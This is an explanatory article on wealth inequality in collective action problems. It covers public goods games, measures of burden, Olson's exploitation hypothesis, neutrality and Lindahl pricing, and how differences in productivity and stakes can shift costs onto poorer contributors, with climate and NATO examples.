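# Wealth inequality and unequal costs in collective action: when the poorer side bears more of the burden

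## The question and how a burden is measured

A public good benefits every member of a group, whether or not they helped to provide it. A stable climate is the usual example, and a flood wall around a village is a smaller one. Because nobody can shut out the people who did not contribute, each member has a reason to leave the work to others. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Real groups are more complicated because their members differ in wealth, in how much it costs them to do the work, and in how much they will suffer if it goes undone.

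The classic answer to who pays for a public good in such a group is the economist Mancur Olson's exploitation hypothesis, which is that richer members carry a disproportionate share of the cost. Later theory, laboratory experiments and climate policy all supply cases in which the poorer side appears to carry more. The conflict comes partly from different assumptions about the group and partly from people using "more" for different quantities. The second problem needs clearing up first.

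### The games

Researchers usually study the problem as a game that people play for money. In the public goods game each player receives an endowment, the money they start with, and decides how much of it to put into a common project and how much to keep. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, write the payoff of player i as

πᵢ = (eᵢ − cᵢ) + rᵢ

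where eᵢ is the endowment, cᵢ is the amount the player gives, and rᵢ is the player's reward from the public good. Each player also has a productivity pᵢ, the units of the public good that one unit of their money produces. Two players together therefore supply C = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂. In the linear version of the game each of them receives half of C.

Suppose two players each have 24 and a productivity of 1.6. If both give everything, each ends with 38.4. If both keep everything, each ends with 24. If only one gives everything and the other gives nothing, the giver ends with 19.2 and the other player with 43.2. Each unit given costs the giver 1 and returns 0.8 to them, whatever the other player does, so a player always earns more by keeping the money, even though giving it always raises the pair's total. Free-riding means taking the benefit and leaving the cost to others.

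A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A single round of the linear game has exactly one, in which nobody gives anything. Self-interested players can settle on an equilibrium even though it may be bad for all of them. When the same two people play repeatedly, each can answer a low contribution with a low one, and Wang and colleagues show that positive giving can then be an equilibrium as well. Giving nothing usually remains one.

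In the threshold game, every player receives a fixed sum if total contributions reach a target, and nothing if they fall short. In one version that Wang and colleagues ran, both players had 24, a unit of money produced one unit of the good, the target was 24 and the reward was 20 each. If both give 12, each ends with 32. A player who gives 11 instead causes the total to fall short and ends with 13, while a player who gives 13 wastes 1. So 12 and 12 is an equilibrium. But 16 and 8 is also an equilibrium, as is every other way of dividing the 24 in which neither player gives more than the 20 that the good is worth to them. Both giving nothing is an equilibrium too, since neither would spend 24 alone to gain 20. Self-interest therefore rules out very few divisions of the cost, and the players need some other way to settle on one.

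The collective-risk dilemma is a threshold game about avoiding a loss. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised it to model dangerous climate change, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2017) describes the original rules. Six players each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a fund, which has to reach €120. If it does, everyone keeps what they have left. If it does not, the players face a 90%, 50% or 10% risk, depending on the version, of losing everything they kept. At the 90% risk, each player ends up with €4 on average if nobody gives, and with a certain €20 if everybody gives €20 over the ten rounds. Both outcomes are equilibria, because no player can reach the target alone, and a player who gives less when the group is exactly on target puts their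 own savings at risk.

### How the players differ

Players can differ in endowment, productivity, and stake. The exploitation hypothesis is mostly about differences in endowment. Unit cost is the inverse of productivity, so a player whose money is three times as productive pays a third as much for each unit of the good. A player's stake is what they gain if the group provides the good, or lose if it does not.

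Endowment and productivity can reinforce or offset each other. In some of their treatments, Wang and colleagues gave the two players unequal endowments, 36 and 12, and different productivities. Inequality is aligned when the richer player is more productive and misaligned when the poorer player is. Both players always received the same reward from the good, so stakes did not vary.

Under the rules of the collective-risk dilemma, wealthier players have more to lose. A player with €30 left stands to lose €30, while one with €10 left stands to lose only €10. Climate change may well work the other way round, since Vicens and colleagues point out that poor countries will suffer its effects most. *Disrespect Others, Respect the Climate?* (Wisniewski, Zdyrski and Fu, 2025) simulates this case, giving the poor group more to lose from a damaged climate than the rich group. A laboratory finding about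 rich and poor players may therefore not carry over to rich and poor countries, even if the endowments and productivities match well, because the rich have more at stake in the laboratory and the poor may have more at stake in climate change.

### Measuring the burden

Suppose that a rich player has 100 and gives 20, and a poor player has 20 and gives 8. Which of them bears more?

| | Rich player (has 100, gives 20) | Poor player (has 20, gives 8) |
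|---|---|---|
| Absolute contribution | 20 | 8 |
| Contribution share | 20% | 40% |
| Welfare cost, with logarithmic utility | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Units of the good supplied, if the poor player's money is three times as productive | 20 | 24 |

The absolute contribution is the amount a player gives, and by that measure the rich player bears two and a half times as much. The contribution share is that amount divided by the player's endowment, and by that measure the poor player bears twice as much. The welfare cost is the well-being a player loses by contributing. A given sum matters more to someone with little money, and a common way to model this is to let well-being rise with the logarithm of money. The rich player then loses ln 100 − ln 80, or 0.22, and the poor player loses ln 20 − ln 12, or 0.51.

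The last row measures output, which people often treat as evidence of effort. With productivities of 1 and 3, the poor player supplies more of the public good than the rich one while spending less than half as much money. Somebody who counted only units of the good might wrongly infer that the poor player had also paid more.

In this example, the poor bear more of the burden by share but not by amount. The claim that "the poor bear more" therefore has no definite meaning without a stated measure. The same pattern appeared in an experiment by Vicens and colleagues with unequal endowments, where the poorest players gave about half as much money per round as the richest but a much larger share of their means.

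Most people seem to judge generosity by the share of wealth given. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2023) cites the Sunday Times Giving List, a British ranking of donors by the proportion of their wealth they give away. The footballer Marcus Rashford came first in 2021, although he gave less than a tenth of what the runner-up, Lord Sainsbury, gave. But players in a game may benefit more from one measure than another. In the earlier threshold game, with a target of 24 and endowments of 36 and 12, equal amounts would mean 12 each, which takes everything the poor player has. Equal shares would mean 18 and 6, half of each endowment. Both divisions are equilibria. Wang and colleagues suggest that richer players may lean towards equal amounts and poorer players towards equal shares, and that this makes it harder for a group to agree on any division.

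The welfare cost comes closest to what people mean by a burden, but it is also the hardest to establish because it depends on the formula chosen for well-being. With the logarithm, two players who give the same share lose the same amount of well-being, however rich or poor they are. If well-being instead rises with the square root of money, the rich player in the table loses 1.06 and the poor player 1.01, so the rich player now bears slightly more. If the value of an extra unit of money falls faster than the logarithm implies, a poor player loses more than a rich one when both give the same share.

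Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that observing how people behave cannot settle which formula is right without strong further assumptions. Choices reveal which of two outcomes a person prefers, but not by how much. The logarithm and the square root fit a person who always prefers more money to less equally well, yet they disagree about who lost more in the table. Economists often try to get round this by looking at how people treat risk, reasoning that someone who dislikes gambles must value an extra dollar less as they grow richer. Hammitt considers this inference flawed, because a person's attitude to risk is separate from the strength of their preferences between outcomes that are certain. The philosophers Matthew Adler and John Broome disagree, holding that a utility function that represents a person's choices among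 gambles should also count as a measure of that person's well-being. Their position requires assuming that people are neutral towards risk in well-being itself, so both views depend on a judgment. It seems reasonable to assume that losing a given sum hurts a poor person more than a rich one, but how much more depends on the formula, so a careful author should state which one they used and, ideally, try a second.

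All of these measures are also gross, meaning they leave out what the player gets back. In the linear game with endowments of 36 and 12 and a productivity of 1.6 for both players, full cooperation means that each player gives 100% of their endowment. Each then ends with 38.4, so the rich player gains 2.4 and the poor player gains 26.4. Players who give equal shares of their endowments can therefore benefit very unequally, and someone who defines burden as cost minus benefit would say that the rich player got the worse deal.

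### Two meanings of a higher mitigation cost

Mitigation is action that reduces greenhouse gas emissions or removes the gases from the air. People discussing climate policy often say that mitigation costs poorer countries more, but this can mean two things, which lead to different expectations.

A higher cost can mean a higher price per unit, so that a dollar spent in the poorer country removes fewer tons. Such a price discourages voluntary giving. In the two-player linear game, a player with a productivity of 1.9 gets back 0.95 of each unit of money they give, so their net price of giving is 0.05. A player with a productivity of 1.3 gets back 0.65, so their net price is 0.35, seven times as high, and one would expect them to give less.

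The statement can also mean that the poorer side loses more in total when it meets a given requirement. If the same two players must each supply 19 units of the good, the first spends 10 and the second spends 14.6. The higher unit cost now makes the second player spend more, because that player no longer chooses the quantity. Whether a high unit cost raises or lowers what the poor spend depends on whether anyone can hold them to a target.

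A country can, however, bear a heavy total loss without a high unit cost. *Comparing emissions mitigation efforts across countries* (Aldy, Pizer and Akimoto, 2016) projects emissions under the pledges governments made before the 2015 Paris climate conference. It puts China's at 1.13 kilograms per dollar of GDP in 2030 and those of the United States at 0.27 kilograms in 2025. If each country cut a tenth of those emissions at an average cost of $50 a ton, the total cost would be about 0.57% of GDP in China and 0.14% in the United States. China's burden relative to income would be about four times as large at the same price per ton, because the poorer economy emits more for each dollar it earns.

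Aldy and colleagues regard total cost as the measure closest to an economist's idea of effort, though only modeling can estimate it and modelers disagree. A carbon price measures effort per ton but not the number of tons cut. Cuts relative to a past year are easy to observe but can mislead badly. Russia's pledge, for example, amounted to a 28% reduction from its 1990 emissions but a 14% increase on its 2005 emissions. No single measure met all of Aldy and colleagues' criteria, and they recommend using several together. In *Comparability of Developed Country Mitigation Efforts*, the US climate policy institute C2ES expected governments to stress whichever measures most favor their own positions.

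Theoretical models use "cost" in another sense. In the simulation by Wisniewski and colleagues, each person either mitigates or does not, and the "cost of mitigation" is a fixed charge on everyone who does. A separate number sets how much more one rich mitigator achieves than one poor mitigator. Dividing the charge by that number gives something like a unit cost for the rich group, but only the charge directly enters a person's own payoff. Better technology for the rich therefore lowers their unit cost in this model without giving any of them a direct reason to act, whereas in the linear public goods game a lower unit cost always makes giving cheaper for the giver.

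## Equilibrium when contributors differ only in wealth

Suppose that everyone in a group wants the public good equally and pays the same price per unit, so that they differ only in wealth. Economists worked out this case first, and it is the clearest example of the rich bearing the burden for the poor.

### Olson's argument

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, wrote mainly about large groups, which he expected to provide little or none of a collective good. He thought small groups could do better, because one member might gain enough from the good to make buying some of it alone worthwhile.

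Olson's example was a group of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. The owner of a vast estate saves more from a rebate than the owner of a modest cottage. Suppose the estate's owner gets 80% of the group's savings and the cottage's owner gets 20%. The estate's owner will keep spending on lobbying until another dollar saves the group only $1.25, because 80% of $1.25 is $1. At that point another dollar would save only 25 cents for the cottage's owner, who therefore spends nothing. The estate's owner pays the whole cost and gets 80% of the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He regretted the word's moral overtones, and meant only that sacrifices and benefits were out of proportion.

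Olson doubted that bargaining would help the estate owner much. The estate owner would lose four times as much as the cottage owner if the lobbying stopped, so a threat to stop is hard to believe.

The "great" member in this argument is the one with the largest stake. Wealth matters because rich people often have more at stake, or want more of the good because they can afford it. The argument also leaves out income effects. After spending heavily, the estate's owner values the remaining money more, while the cottage's owner has received a free tax cut and may now be willing to pay for a slightly larger one. Olson credited the economist Richard Zeckhauser with pointing out that these effects tend to keep the largest member from paying for everything. In a dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), he held that income effects make the result less extreme but don't remove the disproportion.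 Working out how much remains requires a model in which people weigh their own consumption against the public good.

### The voluntary-provision model

The standard model comes from *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) and *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). In the linear game of the previous section, payoffs were in money and a single round ended with nobody giving. Here a player's utility, or well-being, depends on x, the money they keep, and G, the total amount of the public good. A person with plenty of money and hardly any flood protection will pay for some protection even though the neighbors benefit too.

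Each player divides their wealth between private consumption and a public good, and wants more of both as they get richer. One unit of money buys one unit of the public good, whoever spends it. Each player chooses how much to give, taking everyone else's gifts as fixed. Bergstrom and colleagues proved that this game always has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

The simplest utility function is x times G. An extra unit of money kept raises a player's utility by G, and an extra unit of the public good raises it by x. A player with x above G gains by giving more until the two are equal. A player with x below G would like to take money out of the public good but can't, so they give nothing.

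The same reasoning holds for other utility functions, though the stopping point differs. Whether a player wants to give another unit depends only on x and G. Everyone has the same tastes and faces the same G, so all givers must stop at the same x, called x\*. Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy*, derive the exploitation hypothesis from this. A giver with endowment e gives everything above x\*, so the gift, e − x\*, rises one for one with wealth. The share of the endowment given, 1 − x\*/e, also rises with wealth. Anyone whose endowment is x\* or less gives nothing.

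Buchholz and Sandler give an example with three players whose wealth is 1, 2 and 3. If all three gave, each would keep an amount equal to the public good, G, so their total wealth of 6 would split into four equal parts of 1.5. But the poorest player has only 1, so only the other two give. Their combined wealth of 5 splits into three equal parts, one kept by each giver and one for the public good, so G is 5/3.

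| Endowment | Gives | Contribution share | Keeps | Utility (x times G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 17% | 5/3 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 44% | 5/3 | 2.78 |

Nobody gains by deviating. If the richest player gave 0.1 less, they would keep 1.77, but G would fall to 1.57 and their utility would drop to 2.77.

The richest player bears the largest burden by every measure in the previous section. With logarithmic utility, the welfare cost of the gifts is 0.59 for the richest player, 0.18 for the middle one and zero for the poorest. The richest player started with 50% more than the middle one but ends up no better off. The poorest player free-rides but is still the worst off, because free-riding doesn't fully make up for having less wealth.

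### Why transfers among givers change nothing

Suppose someone takes 0.5 from the richest player and hands it to the middle one, so that each has 2.5. The middle player raises their gift by the full 0.5, and the richest player cuts theirs by the same amount. Each now gives 0.83 and keeps 5/3, and the total gift G is still 5/3.

Warr proved that this holds in general, even when tastes differ. In equilibrium, the amount a giver keeps depends only on G and on that person's tastes, so one can write it as f(G), with a different f for each person. The givers' total wealth W minus their total gifts must equal the total they keep:

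W − G = f₁(G) + f₂(G) + …

This equation contains only the sum of the endowments, so one can solve for G without knowing who owns what. In the example, the equation is 5 − G = 2G. Economists had previously assumed that moving income to people who give away more of each extra dollar would raise total contributions.

The theorem applies only if everyone whose income changes is a giver and nobody loses more than they were giving. Ley's (1996) survey shows these bounds geometrically. In the example, the middle player can lose at most 1/3 and the richest at most 4/3 for the result to hold. The theorem also covers only one public good.

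Transfers that reach the poorest player do change provision. If the 0.5 goes from the richest player to the poorest, the endowments become 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The richest player gives less, the poorest keeps all of the new money, and G falls from 1.67 to 1.5. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among the surprises of the 1986 paper that making incomes more equal can reduce voluntary provision of a public good. The poorest player's utility rises from 1.67 to 2.25, while the utility of each of the other two falls to 2.25.

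A transfer in the opposite direction, from poor to rich, can raise provision, and sometimes everyone gains from it. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe this result and credit it to Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler. For example, if one player has 5 and three players have 2 each, only the rich player gives, G is 2.5, and each poor player has a utility of 5. If each poor player transfers 0.1 to the rich one, G rises to 2.65, and each poor player's utility rises to 1.9 × 2.65, or about 5.04. A poor player who did this alone would lose, so the three have to act together, which is the same kind of collective action problem that the transfer was meant to ease.

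Taking from the poor does not usually help them. Ley also covers a theorem by Itaya, de Meza and Myles about two players with the same tastes, the poorer of whom has just enough to match the richer one's private consumption while giving nothing to the public good. A small transfer from poor to rich then raises the group's total well-being, because the rich player spends part of it on the public good. With endowments of 1 and 2, each player has a utility of 1. Moving 0.2 to the richer player changes the utilities to 0.88 and 1.21, which raises the sum from 2 to 2.09, but anyone who judges a society by its worst-off member would reject the transfer.

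Neutrality also depends on people caring only about the total contributed, not about their own part in it. Andreoni (1990) assumed that people also get some satisfaction from giving. One person's dollar is then no longer a perfect substitute for another's, and moving income to people who care more about the total increases total contributions. According to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, the neutrality theorem also fails if contributors take into account that their gifts change the relative prices of private goods.

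*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested the theorem in the laboratory by unexpectedly redistributing income within groups, towards equality in some treatments and away from it in others. Total gifts did not change, as Warr predicted, but individual players adjusted their gifts by less than the theory requires. Those who gained money must therefore have kept some of it for themselves, and those who lost money must have absorbed some of the loss. The experiment supports neutrality for total gifts, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that transfers leave everyone's private consumption unchanged.

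### Why cooperation can cost the poorest player

With utility x times G, the group does best to spend half its total wealth on the public good. In the example that is 3, but the voluntary equilibrium provides only 1.67. According to Olson, a group reaches the best amount voluntarily only if its members share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportion as they share its benefit. He compared a group that fails this condition to a farm where the tenant buys all the fertilizer but gives the landlord part of the crop. The tenant buys too little because the landlord gets some of the return.

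The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl had proposed a way of meeting this condition in 1919. Each person faces a personal price for the public good, and the prices add up to the cost of a unit. Everyone states how much they would want at their own price, and the prices change until everyone wants the same amount. In this Lindahl equilibrium, each person's price equals what one more unit is worth to them, so people pay according to their benefit.

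With utility x times G, a player facing any fixed price spends half their endowment on the public good. The three players therefore give 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and G is 3. Their prices are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The table shows who gains when the group moves from the voluntary equilibrium to this one.

| Endowment | Share of total cost, voluntary | Share of total cost, Lindahl | Utility, voluntary | Utility, Lindahl |
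|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 17% | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 2.78 | 3 |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 2.78 | 4.5 |

The poorest player is worse off, even though everyone now gives the same share of their endowment and, with logarithmic utility, loses the same amount of utility from giving. That player used to give nothing and now gives half of their endowment. With this utility function, halving x makes a player better off only if G more than doubles, but G rises only by a factor of 1.8.

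Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, separate two effects of moving from the voluntary equilibrium to Lindahl pricing. The group provides more of the good, which helps everyone, and it divides the cost differently, which helps some and hurts others. Any giver whose share of the cost does not rise always gains. The richest player's share falls from 80% to 50%, so that player gains from both effects. The middle player's share rises, but the increase in the good more than makes up for it. If the poorest player had to pay a sixth of the cost while G stayed at 1.67, their utility would fall to 1.20. Raising G to 3 brings it back only to 1.5, still below its starting level. Buchholz and colleagues describe the voluntary equilibrium as a hidden form of redistribution, which the poor lose under Lindahl pricing.

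The loss comes from how Lindahl pricing divides the cost, and a group can cooperate without it. Suppose the three players gave 0.3, 1 and 1.7. G would still be 3, and their utilities would be 2.1, 3 and 3.9, so all of them would be better off than in the voluntary equilibrium. The poorest player gains from any agreement to provide 3 units in which they contribute less than 0.44. A poor member would be right to refuse to pay according to benefit here unless compensated, despite the rule's obvious appeal as a fair one. Buchholz and colleagues draw a similar lesson for climate agreements, where a country will join only if it expects to do better inside than outside, and they see a role for transfers between countries.

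They also show that when two countries have the same utility function, both gain only if each has between 4/9 and 5/9 of their combined income. Both gain at a split of 55 to 45 but not at 60 to 40, so the poorer country can lose even without extreme inequality. More countries can lose when inequality is more extreme, and for any number of countries there is some distribution of income under which only one gains.

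Adding players usually helps ensure that nobody loses from Lindahl pricing. Buchholz and colleagues consider copying the whole group, so that there are two or more players of each type. The voluntary total barely grows, because each contributor gives less when others give more, while the Lindahl total grows in proportion to the group's wealth. With two copies of each of the three players in the example, voluntary provision rises from 1.67 to 2, and Lindahl provision doubles from 3 to 6. The poorest players' utility is then 2 in the voluntary equilibrium and 3 under Lindahl pricing, so nobody loses any more. For the utility function x times G, three copies are always enough to ensure this, however unequal the original group was.

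This result is a little less reassuring than it sounds, because copying a group also copies its rich members. If one player holds more than half of all the wealth and is the only giver, the voluntary equilibrium in this model already provides more than half of the best amount. Lindahl pricing would halve every poor player's consumption without doubling G, so all the poor players would lose, whether there were three or two hundred. The poor are protected from this loss when there are several rich players who free-ride on one another.

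### Limits of the model

The model is hard to reconcile with large groups in which many people give. With ten copies of each of the three players, only the ten richest give anything, and each of them gives about 0.27 out of 3. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in the model the fraction of people who give shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. He thought this conflicted with even the broadest facts about charity, and that the model had "little, if any, predictive power" there. The model may suit small groups of governments better, since governments presumably get less satisfaction from the act of giving.

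Buchholz and Sandler note that economists in this field usually measure a country's wealth by its total GDP rather than income per person, because total output better reflects how much the country could provide. The first application of the model to countries, on military spending in NATO, also used total GDP. A populous country whose citizens are poor can therefore count as rich. It could then carry a large part of the cost, as the exploitation hypothesis predicts, while people comparing incomes per person would see the poorer side paying more.

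The game also lasts for a single round, and each player takes the others' gifts as fixed. Governments, however, deal with each other for decades and can respond to what the others do. With repeated play, as with a threshold good, there can be many equilibria, and then the theory gives no single prediction of who pays.

Who bears more depends most on the assumptions that all players have the same tastes and the same costs. Neutrality still holds when tastes differ, but the exploitation hypothesis does not, because givers with different tastes stop giving at different values of x. If the poorest player in the example wants the good more than the others do, or can supply it at a lower cost, that player may give the most and the richest may give nothing.

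## Equilibrium when costs and stakes also differ

In the voluntary-provision model, richer people give more because they want more of the public good. A larger stake or a lower unit cost can also lead someone to give more, and a poor person may have either. Buchholz and Sandler used this to explain why the exploitation hypothesis sometimes fails, keeping the rest of the model and asking who gives most when players differ in something other than wealth.

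### Three exploitation hypotheses

Olson's hypothesis is that the rich bear a disproportionate share of the burden of providing a collective good. Buchholz and Sandler hypothesize that the same is true of people who value the good more highly and people who can produce it more cheaply.

Their examples use the utility function x times Gᵅ, where x is again the money a player keeps, G is the total amount of the public good, and α measures how much the player values the good. For a player with α = 1/2, 1% more of the public good is worth as much as 0.5% more private consumption. The parameter α is the closest thing in the model to a stake. Each player also has a productivity, p. In the previous section, α and p were 1 for everybody.

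Suppose three players each have a wealth of 1 and a productivity of 1, but their values of α are 1/2, 3/4 and 1. In equilibrium they give 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so the player with the strongest preference gives the most. If they instead all have α = 1 but their productivities are 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, they give 0, 0.17 and 0.44, and the most productive player gives the most.

The reasoning doesn't depend on this utility function. For any given amount of the public good, a giver who values it more, or can buy it more cheaply, is content to keep less money. If everyone starts with the same wealth, the person who keeps less gives more.

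A player may also give more because giving brings a private benefit. Some people enjoy giving, and a country that burns less coal to protect the climate also gets cleaner air. Buchholz and Sandler show that these side benefits work like a stronger preference for the public good, so the players who get more of them bear more of the burden than those who get less.

### When the poorer player gives the larger share

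These effects can pull in opposite directions when wealth differs too. A giver stops when one more unit of money is worth the same in either use. A unit kept raises utility by Gᵅ. A unit given produces p units of the good, each of which raises utility by αxGᵅ⁻¹. Setting the two equal gives G = αpx, so a giver keeps G/(αp). If the giver's endowment is e, the contribution share is

share = 1 − G/(αpe)

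Everyone faces the same G, so the contributor with the larger αpe gives the larger share. A player whose αpe is no larger than G gives nothing. The poorer of two contributors therefore gives the larger share exactly when their αp is larger than the richer contributor's by a factor greater than the wealth gap. If the richer player is four times as wealthy, the poorer player's αp must be more than four times as large, as it would be if they were twice as productive and valued the good two and a half times as much. Under the same condition, the poorer player also has the larger welfare cost when it is measured with the logarithm, because that measure depends only on the share given.

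An example in an earlier version of the article, *The Exploitation Hypothesis in a Public Good Economy* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2016), falls exactly on the boundary. One player has wealth 1 and the other has wealth 2, but the richer player is half as productive. Both give a third of their wealth.

The poorer player needs a larger advantage to give more money in absolute terms. The table shows what happens when the poorer player has wealth 1 and is more productive, the richer player has wealth 4, and both have α = 1.

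| Poorer player's productivity relative to the richer player's | Poorer player gives | Richer player gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0 | 2 (50%) |
| 4 times | 0.33 (33%) | 1.33 (33%) |
| 6 times | 0.44 (44%) | 0.67 (17%) |
| 7 times | 0.48 (48%) | 0.33 (8%) |
| 8 times | 0.50 (50%) | 0 |

The poorer player gives a larger share of their wealth than the richer player when they are more than four times as productive, and a larger amount when they are more than about 6.6 times as productive. If the poorer player instead has only a larger stake, they may never give the larger amount. For example, if both players have a productivity of 1 and the richer player has α = 1, the richer player gives more than 1.5 however much the poorer player cares about the good, and the poorer player has only 1 to give.

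The figure of four also depends on this particular utility function, x times Gᵅ, for which the elasticity of substitution, s, is 1. This elasticity measures how readily a person accepts one good in place of another. In the standard family of utility functions that allows other values of s, the share becomes 1 − G/((αp)ˢe). If s is 2, an advantage of just over two offsets a fourfold gap in wealth. If s is 0.5, the advantage has to exceed 16. A reversal is therefore much harder to get when people regard private consumption and the public good as poor substitutes.

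Buchholz and Sandler give two examples in which three players have endowments of 1, 2 and 3, and the poorest gives most while the richest gives nothing. In the first, the players have equal productivity, but α is 1 for the poorest, 1/3 for the middle player and 1/6 for the richest. In the second, α is 1 for everyone and productivity takes those three values instead. In both examples, αpe is 1 for the poorest player, 2/3 for the middle one and 1/2 for the richest.

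| Endowment | α or p | Gives, when α differs | Gives, when p differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/5 (40%) | 4/9 (44%) |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/5 (10%) | 1/3 (17%) |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

When α differs, the poorest player keeps G and the middle player keeps 3G. Their gifts add up to G, so G = (1 − G) + (2 − 3G), which gives G = 3/5. The richest player's αpe is 1/2, which is below G, so they have no reason to give. When productivity differs, the middle player's money buys a third as much, so G = (1 − G) + (2 − 3G)/3, which gives G = 5/9. The poorest player then supplies 80% of the good.

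Buchholz and Sandler mistakenly give the middle player's contribution in the productivity example as 1/6. That player starts with 2 and keeps 5/3, so the contribution is 1/3, which is 1/6 of the endowment. The ranking of the players is the same with either figure.

In both examples, the richest player has three times as much money as the poorest but only a sixth of the stake or productivity, so the poorest player's advantage is much larger than the wealth gap. Misaligned inequality, where the poorer player is more productive, isn't enough on its own to reverse the exploitation hypothesis. When inequality is aligned, so that the richer player is also more productive, the two effects reinforce each other. Buchholz and Sandler give the example of protecting the ozone layer. The United States, Japan and many European countries could replace the damaging chemicals sooner than poorer countries,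 and the Montreal Protocol required more of them and had them pay into a fund to help the others.

### Evidence from alliances and climate policy

In 1964, NATO members with larger GDPs tended to spend a larger share of GDP on defense, as Olson and Zeckhauser had predicted. By 2000 there were clear exceptions. Greece spent 3.6% and Turkey 3.7%, while the United Kingdom spent 2.4% and Germany 1.5%. Buchholz and Sandler attribute this to the old quarrel between Greece and Turkey, which gave both a stronger preference for defense. This is a rather weak example of poorer allies bearing more of the shared burden, because weapons that one ally buys out of fear of another do little for the alliance as a whole.

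Israel and the United States fit the theory better. Israel spent 23% of its GDP on defense in 1970 and the United States spent 7.7%. In 2014 the figures were 5.2% and 3.5%. Israel has more at stake in the region than its richer ally, and its costs are lower because it doesn't have to send forces across an ocean.

Other explanations are nearly circular. In 2000 Denmark spent a larger share of its GDP on peacekeeping than any other NATO member, although its economy ranked 13th of 18. Buchholz and Sandler attribute this to Danish political attitudes, and they explain Germany's ambitious climate policy partly by the strength of its Green Party. These accounts are plausible, but a strong preference can't explain high spending if the spending is the main evidence for the preference. A convincing test would need a separate measure of how much each country wants the good.

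Costs are easier to observe. Buchholz and Sandler expect countries that rely on cheap coal, such as India, China and Poland, to be reluctant to act on climate change because switching to other energy is expensive for them. They also note that US greenhouse gas emissions fell by 9% between 2005 and 2013, largely because cheap shale gas replaced coal.

A country's population also matters. Buchholz and Sandler cite Boadway and Hayashi's result that, among contributing countries, the more populous ones consume less and are worse off, whatever their income per person.

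### Why being productive is a disadvantage

In the example with three equally wealthy players and productivities of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, the least productive player gives nothing and has a utility of 0.28, while the most productive player has a utility of 0.15. Buchholz and Sandler call this the "curse of being more productive". Each player enjoys the same amount of the public good, but the most productive one has spent the most on it. Ihori (1996), in *International public goods and contribution productivity differentials*, similarly concluded that high productivity in contributing does not guarantee a country high welfare.

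A country can even become worse off by improving its own productivity. Suppose two countries each have 1, α = 1, and country B's productivity is 1. The table shows the equilibrium as country A's productivity rises.

| A's productivity | A gives | B gives | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
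| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At a productivity of 0.5, country A free-rides. When its technology improves, it starts to contribute, and country B responds by contributing less. A has to become twice as productive as B before it is as well off as it was with the poor technology, while B gains from every improvement.

A would do better to refuse a free technology that doubled its productivity from 0.5 to 1. Konrad (1992) made this argument about emissions in *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology*, and Buchholz and Konrad published it in a 1994 article of the same name. A country may choose equipment that makes cutting emissions expensive, even when better equipment costs no more, because this commits it to cutting little later, and other countries respond by cutting more. The commitment has to be believable, which is easier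 with a coal plant that will run for decades than with a policy that the next government can undo.

B could pay A to accept the better technology, but a small gift wouldn't work. Once both countries have a productivity of 1, Warr's neutrality theorem applies, and any gift of up to 1/3 leaves both with a utility of 0.44. A gift of 0.42 would make B stop contributing, leaving A with a utility of 0.50 and B with 0.41. Both would be at least slightly better off than with the old technology.

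Konrad argues that the bad technology also helps A in negotiations, because a side that expects more without a deal can demand more in one. If talks fail, A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.25 with the old technology, whereas each would get 0.44 with the new one. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, describes this as a hold-up problem. Countries that have already invested in renewable energy can limit their emissions cheaply, so the others press them to accept tighter limits. Anticipating this, countries invest less before the talks.

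In Harstad's own model, countries that expect a short-term agreement invest less than they would if they expected none. Each expects the talks to solve part of the problem, so its own investment seems less urgent. Everyone can end up worse off than without the agreement, and this is more likely when there are many countries, investment is expensive and the equipment lasts a long time. Harstad's model treats technology as a source of clean energy rather than as a way to lower the cost of each unit of abatement, so the incentive to underinvest doesn't seem to depend on which of the two a model assumes.

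There is little evidence that governments behave like this. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions complained that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already used more renewable energy. This suggests that governments do bring up technology when they bargain, but not that any of them held back investment on purpose. The theory also has a counterexample. In *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Harstad, Lancia and Russo study countries that deal with each other repeatedly and must sustain an agreement without outside enforcement. The best such agreement may require countries to invest more in renewable energy than would otherwise be ideal, because a country with plenty of it is less tempted to break its promise.

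The incentive applies to rich and poor countries alike, so a high unit cost can be a choice. But it applies most clearly to equipment useful only for cutting emissions, because a government that turned down a cleaner power source that was also cheaper to run would also lose the savings.

### Transfers to the cheaper producer

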